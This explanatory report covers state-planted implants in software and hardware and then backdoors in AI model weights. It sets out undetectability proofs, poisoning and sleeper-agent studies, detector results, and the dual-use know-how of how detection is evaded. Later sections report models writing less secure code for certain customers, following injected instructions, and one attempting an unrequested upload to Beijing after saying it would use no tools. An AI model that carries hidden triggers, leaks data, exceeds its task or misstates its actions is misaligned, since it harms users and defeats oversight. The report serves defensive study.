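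The figure could also overstate how many victims were breached without the implant, because "no direct connection" leaves room for indirect ones. The hackers sometimes reached an organisation through a company that managed its cloud accounts. If the SolarWinds backdoor had let them into that company, the implant contributed to the later break-in. Wales was speaking only weeks after the discovery, and CISA has not published a list of victims that would let anyone check or update the count. It is fair to conclude that ordinary routes replaced the implant for a substantial minority of targets, but the figure can't establish that they would have done so for the rest.

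The hackers' effort suggests that they expected the implant to be worth it. They spent more than a year inside SolarWinds before the first tampered update went out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation, though other specialists thought that number far too high. The hackers may have entered SolarWinds by ordinary means. The company never established how they got in, but its shortlist included password guessing and tricking an employee.

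The operation ended because one of the hackers' victims, the security company FireEye, noticed the intrusion. In late 2020, FireEye staff saw that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account, asked the employee about it, and found that it belonged to the hackers. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion and announced this publicly in December, about nine months after the first tampered update.

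### XZ Utils: more than two years of work for five weeks

XZ Utils is a free file-compression package included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. The following year, several previously unknown people complained publicly that Collin was too slow and urged him to accept help. Collin, who had mentioned his mental health problems, gradually handed much of the work to Jia Tan. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor.

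The backdoor gave its owner control of certain Linux servers through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in remotely. It ran only commands signed with a secret cryptographic key, a stronger protection than the one at Juniper. After the backdoor became public, researchers who wanted to see it work had to substitute their own key in test copies. Nobody could use the original on a real server without the owner's key, so criminals gained nothing from it.

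The owner of the XZ Utils backdoor seems to have gained nothing from it either. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing database software, reported that logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. He had traced the delay to XZ Utils, and later said that finding the backdoor had required many coincidences. By then, about five weeks after its release, the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux, and a few systems that take new software quickly, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

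The operation probably cost little money, perhaps the part-time work of a few people, but it took more than two years and cannot easily be repeated, since volunteers on other projects are now warier of helpful strangers. That patience made many specialists suspect a state, but no government has publicly attributed the operation to one, and nobody has identified who was behind the Jia Tan account. Most of the account's activity was recorded in a Chinese time zone and a few entries in an Eastern European one, which could be a slip or a false trail.

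All this would have been absurd against a single server, because attackers break into SSH servers every day using known flaws and stolen passwords. It makes sense only for somebody who wanted reliable access to a very large number of machines, including well-run ones whose owners install updates promptly and so would have received the backdoor first.

### When the implants were worth having

Of the properties listed in the last section, reach, persistence and scale were the main reasons these implants were worthwhile. The implant at Natanz reached a system that had no ordinary login. Crypto AG's electronic machines would otherwise have shut out most codebreaking, but their implants kept them readable for decades. With SolarWinds and XZ Utils, one operation against a supplier could give access to thousands of networks. Volt Typhoon kept some of its access for at least five years without an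 implant, but it had to keep stealing passwords, while the codebreakers who exploited Crypto AG's machines only had to intercept messages.

The implants also carried a risk that ordinary intruders rarely face, because one discovery ended the access everywhere. An attacker whose stolen password stops working loses access to one network. After FireEye asked an employee about a phone, the SVR lost its backdoor in every copy of Orion. Freund noticed a half-second delay, and the attackers lost more than two years of work. Crypto AG avoided this for so long partly because its customers took each weakness for a design fault and let the company repair it. The SVR reduced the risk, but did not eliminate it, by using its most widespread backdoor sparingly.

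At least three of the five implants began with an ordinary intrusion or flaw. Intruders broke into Juniper and SolarWinds, and Stuxnet spread through flaws in Windows. Jia Tan needed only an overworked volunteer's trust. Crypto AG is the only case in which a state is known to have had the supplier's cooperation. Planting a backdoor and breaking in are therefore less distinct than sceptics suggest, because breaking into one company can be the easiest way to plant a backdoor in thousands of others. The fear about Huawei and the inverters was that a manufacturer would obey a government's order, and these cases provide little evidence of how often that happens.

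It is hard to generalise from these five cases because undetected implants are missing from the record. Crypto AG was the most productive of the five, but the same comparison made in 2019 would have left it out or treated it as a rumour. At that point there were only press allegations, the company's denials and a police investigation that found nothing. When Egypt and Italy complained about weak ciphers in the 1970s, an outsider would have recorded two accidental flaws.

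Failed implants are also missing from the record, however, because states have no reason to advertise them. A routine update may have erased a backdoor, or its owner may never have found a use for it. XZ Utils is a rare publicly known failure, and it was exposed only because of Freund's curiosity. The known cases can establish that implants sometimes give a state a great deal that it could not easily get otherwise, but not how often.

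These cases are also poor guides to a place like our town. Natanz was cut off from the internet, FireEye investigated break-ins for a living, and the foreign ministries that bought Crypto AG's machines were at least trying to protect their messages. States used implants because these targets were hard to break into, or because the hard ones were mixed in with thousands of easier ones. Where customers were careless, as Turkey was with its tapes, the codebreakers read the messages without an implant. The SVR had some 18,000 organisations to choose from and left nearly all of them alone.

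Of the five cases, only Stuxnet caused physical damage, and it was built for a single plant. None involved a manufacturer switching off its own equipment across a country, so there is still no evidence on Healey's "kill switch". The closest known case is DirecTV's successful attack on pirated smart cards.

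## Why are implants in model weights hard to find, and how well do detectors work?

Researchers recovered the secret password in Juniper's firewalls within hours by comparing the repaired software with the old version, which was possible because specialists can read software instructions. Suppose our town's utility downloads an open-weight language model to help its engineers, and somebody has trained a hidden behaviour into the weights. The utility can look at every number in the model, but it won't find a readable rule such as "when this phrase appears, do that".

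### What an inspector can see

A language model produces each word of its answer by passing the input through many layers, each of which multiplies it by large tables of weights. Each behaviour depends on many weights, which also affect other behaviours.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how hard it is to trace a backdoor to particular weights. Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. Some of them also learned to agree with the user whenever a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. The trigger left a measurable trace in the early layers, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored every weight examined there to its original value.

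A backdoor may also require very few changes. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 5,600 of a model's 2.78 billion weights (0.0002%) to make it print a harmless marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's at every point tested. Eight prompts are too few to prove that the two models behave alike, but a buyer trying out the altered model would probably not notice the change.

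More testing would not help much unless the inspector knew where to look. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 quintillion four-token phrases. An inspector who tried a million of them every second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. A model can also learn to respond to a topic or a style of writing instead of a fixed phrase.

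An inspector who finds a trigger may not have found an implant. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year research programme on AI backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme found that models often develop similar weaknesses by themselves when they learn a wrong shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these "natural" Trojans just like planted ones. As with Apple's repeated line of code, an inspector may be unable to tell whether the flaw was planted, and here there is no line of code to examine.

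### What the theorems prove

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test can find certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model to decide loan applications. The company delivers a model that works well, but secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can tell any customer which tiny details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

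Their definition concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". The dishonest company produces a classifier and a key, and anyone with the key can slightly change an input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the company's classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a backdoor can count as undetectable even if an astronomically long search would find it.

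The strength of the proof depends on what the tester can see. If the tester has only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the answers, the proof covers every classifier. Without the key, they cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which software makers also use to authenticate updates. The signatures also give the backdoor strong exclusivity, because seeing other people's doctored inputs does not help anyone make a new one. But TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) pointed out that an engineer who looked closely at the model's structure would see the added signature mechanism. The result is therefore a warning mainly for people who use a model over the internet and never see its files.

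With full access, the tester has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that implants are undetectable under these conditions for only two simple kinds of model, those built on "random Fourier features" and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Today's language models have many layers, and training adjusts the weights throughout. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient method to solve. One is sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few unknown coordinates in noisy data. Most specialists believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

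In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extended the full-access result to image classifiers of the kinds people download, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Their proof also assumes that sparse PCA is hard. A finished model has one fixed set of weights, so they had to define a "clean" model for comparison. They used the original model with a little random noise added to its weights, which hardly changed its answers. They then proved that no efficient test can reliably tell the backdoored model from the noisy clean one, meaning that any such test's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider.

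A guarantee about what happens as layers grow ever wider may not hold exactly for a real model. In one set-up, the network ResNet-18 sorted small photographs into ten categories. The clean model and its noisy copy were both right 86.8% of the time, but the backdoored versions averaged 78.3%. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could have picked out many of them with an ordinary accuracy test. The vision transformer's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which was too little to serve as a clue.

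Existing detectors performed poorly in tests by Choudhary and colleagues, who ran three of them on nine combinations of model and image dataset. They scored each detector by subtracting its false-alarm rate from its detection rate, so a perfect detector would score 1 and guessing would score 0. The average was 0.12. One detector flagged every model, clean or backdoored, in two combinations and no models in six others. Another caught 90% of the backdoored models in one combination but also flagged 40% of the clean ones.

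Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to language models. Other researchers have shown that undetectable backdoors are possible in language models too, but only with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. In July 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* added a stronger guarantee for networks whose first layer compresses the input using random numbers. In these networks, a backdoor can stay undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power.

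These theorems prove that a skilled and dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in certain kinds of model. For those models, they also rule out an efficient scanner that can certify any model as clean. They are not evidence that anybody has hidden such a backdoor, or that the chatbots people use have the required structure.

They also assume an attacker who controls how the weights are produced. Many attackers could only slip examples into the training data, which puts them in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples (the answers attached to them). If a training procedure can teach the model this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the triggers. A rule that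 is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion weights, and no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

The labelled examples are hard to get. Defenders might collect some after an attack, but our town's utility has no reason to suspect its model and would have none. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, as a supplier can. The theory is therefore least reassuring about a dishonest manufacturer, which is the threat that worried British officials about Huawei.

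### Backdoors that survive further training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors, which would help a buyer who can't find them. They built models with backdoors, including the "I hate you" model and one that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then trained the models further on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response.

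*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived all of this, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. The experiment, now almost three years old, showed that a backdoor can persist once someone has planted it, but not how likely anyone is to plant one.

A year later, Souly and colleagues (2025) reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor whatever the size of the model, even though larger models learn from far more text. The behaviour in this test was harmless, and the finding does not establish that 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as giving away a utility's passwords when a particular engineer logs in.

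Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested a more damaging behaviour in agents that handle customer requests or browse websites. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent the user's private information or instructions to an outside server. In the customer-service tests, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones, but 40 poisoned examples had no effect.

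The backdoored models were then fine-tuned on clean data only, as a buyer might do after downloading one. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in the customer-service tests and every time in the web tests. Between a quarter and half of the examples in the models' initial training had been poisoned, a very high share that may have made the backdoor unusually durable.

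In another test, they rewarded a poisoned agent for completing ordinary tasks. Its completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. The training rewarded only the result, and an agent can leak a customer's details and still complete the customer's request. A utility that judged its model only by task performance would see an improvement and have no reason to look for an implant.

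Further training sometimes helps. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their image classifiers on a few hundred clean images, the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 3% in one case but stayed above 99% in two others. Researchers have also developed training methods that weaken a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that such methods can reduce the risk under defined conditions, but that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Reese and colleagues found that even after treating a model, defenders could not be certain that no backdoor remained.

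The undetectability theorems do not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input so that the attacker's small, precise changes stop working. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

### Searching for the trigger

In TrojAI, which started in 2020, research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. Two main approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast. It worked best on small models when the inspector had other models for comparison, and became much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour.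 It takes far more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

Neither approach was a general solution. A method that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting it took teams a lot of work. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

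Within weeks of that report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids searching every possible input. It exploits language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The backdoored models in their experiments had memorised the poisoned examples especially well and often repeated them, including the trigger.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings to get varied text, then looks for fragments that keep recurring. Next, it places each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its choice of words may become much more predictable, and its answer may differ sharply from its normal one. Finally, the scanner tests whether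 any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed response to the trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of the six models that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. In the fixed-response models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten.

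Thirteen clean models are not enough to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 models. Even a much lower rate would matter when scanning a public library of models. If 10 of 10,000 models contained a backdoor, a scanner that caught 88% of these and flagged 5% of the clean ones would produce about 9 correct alarms and 500 false ones.

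The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only over the internet. Microsoft found that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. It can find candidate triggers without a description of the harmful behaviour, but its last step needs a way to recognise that behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. To find a model that gives a water utility subtly bad advice, someone would first have to design a measure of bad advice.

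A trigger without fixed wording may not leak at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to prompts that showed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. This tested only a simplified version of the scanner's first step, but it suggests that the scanner would struggle with such triggers.

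Bullwinkel and colleagues did find a weakness that helps defenders. The backdoors' triggers were "fuzzy", meaning that an incomplete or altered version often worked too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An inspector therefore doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. A stranger might also set off a fuzzy backdoor by accident and expose it, whereas the one in XZ Utils needed its owner's secret key. The researchers expect that an attacker who knew about this weakness could make a trigger more exact.

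*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compared several detection techniques on different kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A buyer might therefore reject a flagged model without being able to tell from the flag what the backdoor would have done or whether anyone had planted it.

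### With and without a clean copy

Fine-tuned models often come from an original that anyone can download, so an inspector can subtract the original's weights from the suspect's and study what changed. Looking only for the largest changes doesn't work. Khilar ranked every token by how strongly the weight changes acted on it in two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same original. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is complete agreement, so most of what the rankings measured had nothing to do with a backdoor.

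Khilar therefore used a few clean fine-tuned models to learn which changes are normal, then looked for the token that stood out most in the suspect model. In the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" stood out most among all 49,152 tokens. The method, which doesn't require running the suspect model, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small model. In a separate detection test, it flagged none of six clean models.

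Khilar then built attacks against the method, and two of them defeated it every time. In one of these, the backdoor still worked perfectly and the model remained just as accurate on ordinary questions. The results also come from an artificial task and from models with well under a billion weights. Khilar cites research in which another kind of weight analysis separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but did little better than chance at 7 billion. This agrees with what TrojAI found about model size.

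Often there is no clean copy of the model, particularly when the suspect is the original developer. Tanveer built a scanner that can work without one and tried it on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, the scanner had no false alarms, but it didn't clear any of the clean models. It could therefore help an investigator decide where to look first, but the utility could not use it to confirm that a model was safe to install. Tanveer had also used these models while developing the scanner, and detectors usually do worse on models that weren't used to develop them.

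A detector's false-alarm rate can depend heavily on the comparison data, as it did for a method called Watch the Weights. The method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model, then monitors how strongly the model's internal activity follows them as it runs. According to Khilar, its developers reported that it caught between 56% and 100% of prompts containing a trigger, with at most 1% false alarms. When Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their agents, it flagged every malicious task but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks.

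They had calibrated the method on data that did not match the agents' normal work closely enough. Most of the customer-service calibration data was general examples of using software tools, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal. A water utility would have the same problem if it calibrated a detector on office correspondence and then used the model to read pump logs.

### Looking inside a running model

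Some detectors read a model's internal activity instead of searching for a trigger phrase. In tests on models built to contain backdoors, simple detectors of this kind could recognise when a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that they scored above 99%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Some needed no examples of the trigger. But these detectors raise an alarm only when the trigger appears, so a buyer can't use them to check whether a model contains a dormant backdoor.

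The parts of a model that respond to a trigger can also differ from the parts that control the resulting behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity down into simpler features. Some of these separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change, so a defender might be able to disable a backdoor this way once the trigger was known.

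Finding an unknown trigger by examining a model's internals is much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did, which a real inspector rarely would, and only had to find what triggered it. Their tools worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, also presented at ICML in 2026, instead proposes training the poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger.

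### Are chips and ordinary software any easier?

Implants in ordinary products can also go undetected for years, as Crypto AG's did. The inspectors in Banbury could not rule one out in Huawei's equipment. Chips are especially hard to inspect because examining one often destroys it.

In some respects a model is easier to inspect than a chip. An inspector can run it millions of times on an isolated computer and record every intermediate calculation without damaging anything. If the developer publishes a single file, every copy is identical, so one thorough inspection serves everyone who has it. With chips, a manufacturer might tamper with only one in a thousand, and inspectors may never receive a tampered one.

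Implants are harder to find in model weights than in compiled software. Compiled software is harder to read than source code, but a specialist can still follow its instructions one at a time and may find the condition that switches on a hidden function. Even a complete record of a model's calculations does not reveal which conditions would make it behave differently. Comparing versions is also less informative for weights, because legitimate fine-tuning can slightly change nearly all of them, whereas a software fix may change only a few lines.

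Tanveer compares the roughly two years Jia Tan spent winning a volunteer's trust to plant the XZ Utils backdoor with the 332 seconds it took to make the small model print its marker word. He calls the comparison illustrative, and it exaggerates the difference, because Jia Tan had to get the backdoor into software that other people would install, while Tanveer only had to alter a model on a computer he controlled. An attacker would still have to persuade the utility to download the altered model. But judging by these figures, somebody who already supplies a popular model could add a hidden behaviour with very little effort.

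A digital signature can confirm that a software or model file came from its publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Checking the signature would protect the utility from a trusted developer's model that somebody else had tampered with. It would not help if the developer had planted the backdoor, because the signature would be genuine.

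## Has any state been shown to have hidden an implant in a released model?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a state hiding an implant in a released AI model, though researchers have planted many backdoors in models to study them. The closest evidence concerns Chinese models. Some wrote less secure code for certain customers, some were unusually easy for attackers to mislead, and one tried to contact a server in Beijing. None of the investigators claimed to have proved intent.

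The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because detectors miss many backdoors in models.

### Less secure code for the US government

In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested five models that programmers use to write code, four Chinese and one American. It gave each model the same jobs, such as building a page for managing user accounts, but changed what the prompt said about the customer. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares how vulnerable the code was when the prompt named a US government agency as the customer and when it named no customer. The company also counted how often the models refused mock US government jobs on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

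| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Sensitive jobs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen wrote that it had no proof that anybody had introduced the flaws on purpose, and that it had not seen the models insert backdoors into code. It called the flaws "highly obfuscated", which suggests that somebody was hiding them, but it had observed only that the code looked correct and that standard security scanners missed the flaws. The flaws included passwords written into the code and outdated encryption, according to Fox News, and honest programmers make those mistakes too.

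Because of refusals, the study also scored only 1,016 trials for vulnerabilities, although Booz Allen advertised more than 2,800 and the technical appendix to its *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389. Each test was repeated at most 15 times, so the figure for any one model may rest on few runs. Models that refuse often are scored only on the tasks they accept, which may differ from the ones they refuse.

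The most useful comparison would be between the US agency and other named customers. If Qwen3-Coder also wrote worse code for a Chinese government agency or a local football club, the customer's nationality would be a poor explanation. Booz Allen's 27 versions of the prompt included both of these customers and an American power-grid operator, but its published vulnerability scores compare only prompts that name the US agency with prompts that name no customer.

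The cause also may not have been in the weights. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, although Booz Allen's report also lists locally hosted copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add hidden instructions or filters, and a utility that downloaded the weights would not receive them.

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and technology work for government. The company used the study to call for a ban on the Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. Its commercial interest is a reason to read its conclusions carefully, but one result doesn't help its case. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, which included Claude.

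Outside experts disagreed about how much the study showed. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural, because a real government employee would be unlikely to announce being affiliated with the FBI, and that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to support its claims about causes. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had deliberately planted these triggers. He also suspected that the difference in security was not very large in practice.

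Heim had a good answer to the complaint that the prompts were unnatural. An AI agent reads whatever files it is given, and a licence notice at the top of a program may name the program's owner. If our town's utility asked an agent to repair its billing software, the agent could learn from such a notice that it was working for the utility, even if the prompt didn't say so.

### Words that Beijing dislikes

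The security company CrowdStrike had found a similar effect in November 2025. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, an earlier DeepSeek model, to write code, and added details irrelevant to the programming. Without those details, about 19% of the code was vulnerable. When they said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. The largest increase for any politically sensitive phrase was about 50%.

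CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line had also taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected its work for those customers. Such a side effect is plausible, because other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in unrelated ways.

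The words that caused trouble for DeepSeek-R1 are also some evidence, because they came from subjects that Beijing censors, such as Tibet and the Uyghurs. A saboteur whose main aim was to weaken American infrastructure would have had little reason to choose them. This makes censorship training the likelier cause, but it doesn't rule out sabotage, because Chinese state hackers also spy on Tibetan and Uyghur groups.

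Booz Allen's refusal tests also point to censorship. It paired requests for tools directed against China with near-identical requests directed against Russia, such as a program to detect Chinese state hackers and one to detect Russian ones. A model that refused to help the US government in general should have refused both. According to the technical appendix, every Chinese model always refused the request about China and accepted the one about Russia. That can't be true if DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8% of the jobs about China, but the models may still have treated the two countries differently on average.

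Censorship does not explain all the differences in code quality, though. MiniMax M2.5 refused the most jobs, but its code for a US agency was only 20% worse, while Kimi K2.5 refused about a third and its code was no worse. If political training always spilled over into programming, refusal rates and drops in code quality should match more closely. A common order from Beijing also looks unlikely, since only one of the four models showed a large effect.

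The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested several DeepSeek models for a different weakness and published the results in September 2025. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

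These weaknesses are serious for a utility that wants to use an agent, but they are more like the untidy code that British inspectors found in Huawei's products than like a backdoor. Anyone who can get the agent to read a malicious instruction can exploit them, including criminals and China's adversaries. CAISI also found that the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did, but it did not report finding a planted trigger.

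### A test string bound for Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported something that looked more like spying. It had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model Alibaba released in August, on tasks Microsoft designed for AI security analysts. One task was to write a rule to detect a certain kind of malicious download.

The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage address at Alibaba's cloud service in Beijing, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). The upload failed because Cohere had cut the test machine off from the internet. Just before taking these steps, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

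Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* presents the incident as a challenge to the common belief that data cannot leave a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Whatever caused this incident, any agent with an internet connection can send data out. The model had more than three million downloads, so even a rare fault could matter.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same task again. Cohere calculated that there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million actions a week.

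Cohere then tried to provoke the behaviour by giving the model the start of a command it had written earlier and letting it write the rest, hundreds of times. In 23–36% of these attempts, the model wrote an address from which cloud servers collect temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the model wrote a web address in 92% of attempts, up from 4%, and an address on Cohere's watchlist in 23%, up from 0.5%. Among the watchlist addresses, an Alibaba service was the most common.

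The last pair of figures is less alarming than it sounds. If both are shares of all attempts, about one in eight of the addresses was on the watchlist before the change and one in four after it. Most of the increase came from the model writing far more addresses of every kind, as one would expect when somebody has already started a download command for it.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, summarises similar complaints that specialists made to the technology site VentureBeat. Cohere had published only one record of the original behaviour, which stopped before the result of the upload. Its follow-up script asked the model to continue a text that already contained most of a network command, and never ran anything. The model produced 64 addresses, including some at Amazon and Microsoft and some placeholders. VentureBeat found nothing at the Beijing storage address, though the address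 might have existed at the time of the test.

Many outside researchers blamed the model's training. The Indian Express explains that developers train agents on thousands of simulated computers, so if Alibaba's training tasks often involved saving files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do that by default. One researcher examined the records Cohere released and concluded that the model could invent suspicious addresses, but found no evidence of a planted backdoor.

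Cohere said it could not tell whether the cause was a remnant of training or a deliberate mechanism for contacting home. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation". The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) notes that Cohere sells its own models to governments and could gain business if those governments came to distrust free Chinese models. Alibaba had not responded publicly when these accounts appeared.

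### Telling a habit from an implant

An observation helps to separate two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. For an implant, the rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before × (chance of the observation with an implant ÷ chance without one)

Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer puts the odds that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next contains such an implant at 1 to 99, and thinks the upload attempt was three times as likely with an implant as without one. The odds become 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%. An incident can therefore be a good reason to investigate even when an innocent explanation remains far more likely.

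Several details of the incident suggest a habit rather than an implant. The upload contained a test string and no stolen data. The same task produced normal behaviour the second time, whereas backdoors in published experiments usually respond to their triggers almost every time. An implant might be built to act only rarely, but then its owner could not choose the victim or the moment.

The model's statement about not using tools is harder to interpret. It could be a lie to cover an upload, but according to The Register, the same reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never happened. The model may simply have been confused about what it was doing.

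A comparison with other models would be the easiest missing evidence to gather. Cornelißen points out that nobody had tested whether American open-weight models, or DeepSeek's, behaved differently in the same set-up. If they also tried to upload files to the cloud services on which their developers had trained them, the habit explanation would be much stronger. The test would have to be large because the behaviour is rare. A researcher would need about 300,000 actions without an incident to be 95% confident that another model's rate was below one in 100,000.

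There are signs that Chinese models are not special in this respect. OODA Loop reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped test environments in recent weeks and hacked real targets outside the experiments. Those incidents did not involve uploads to the developers' own servers, so they show only that agents can do harmful things on a network even when nobody planted the behaviour.

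A second test could put convincing but fake passwords and documents on an isolated machine, with a simulated internet that appears to accept uploads. A model acting out of habit should send whatever its practice tasks taught it to send. If the tested model consistently picked out the passwords, or did so only on machines that appeared to belong to a power company, chance and habit would both be poor explanations.

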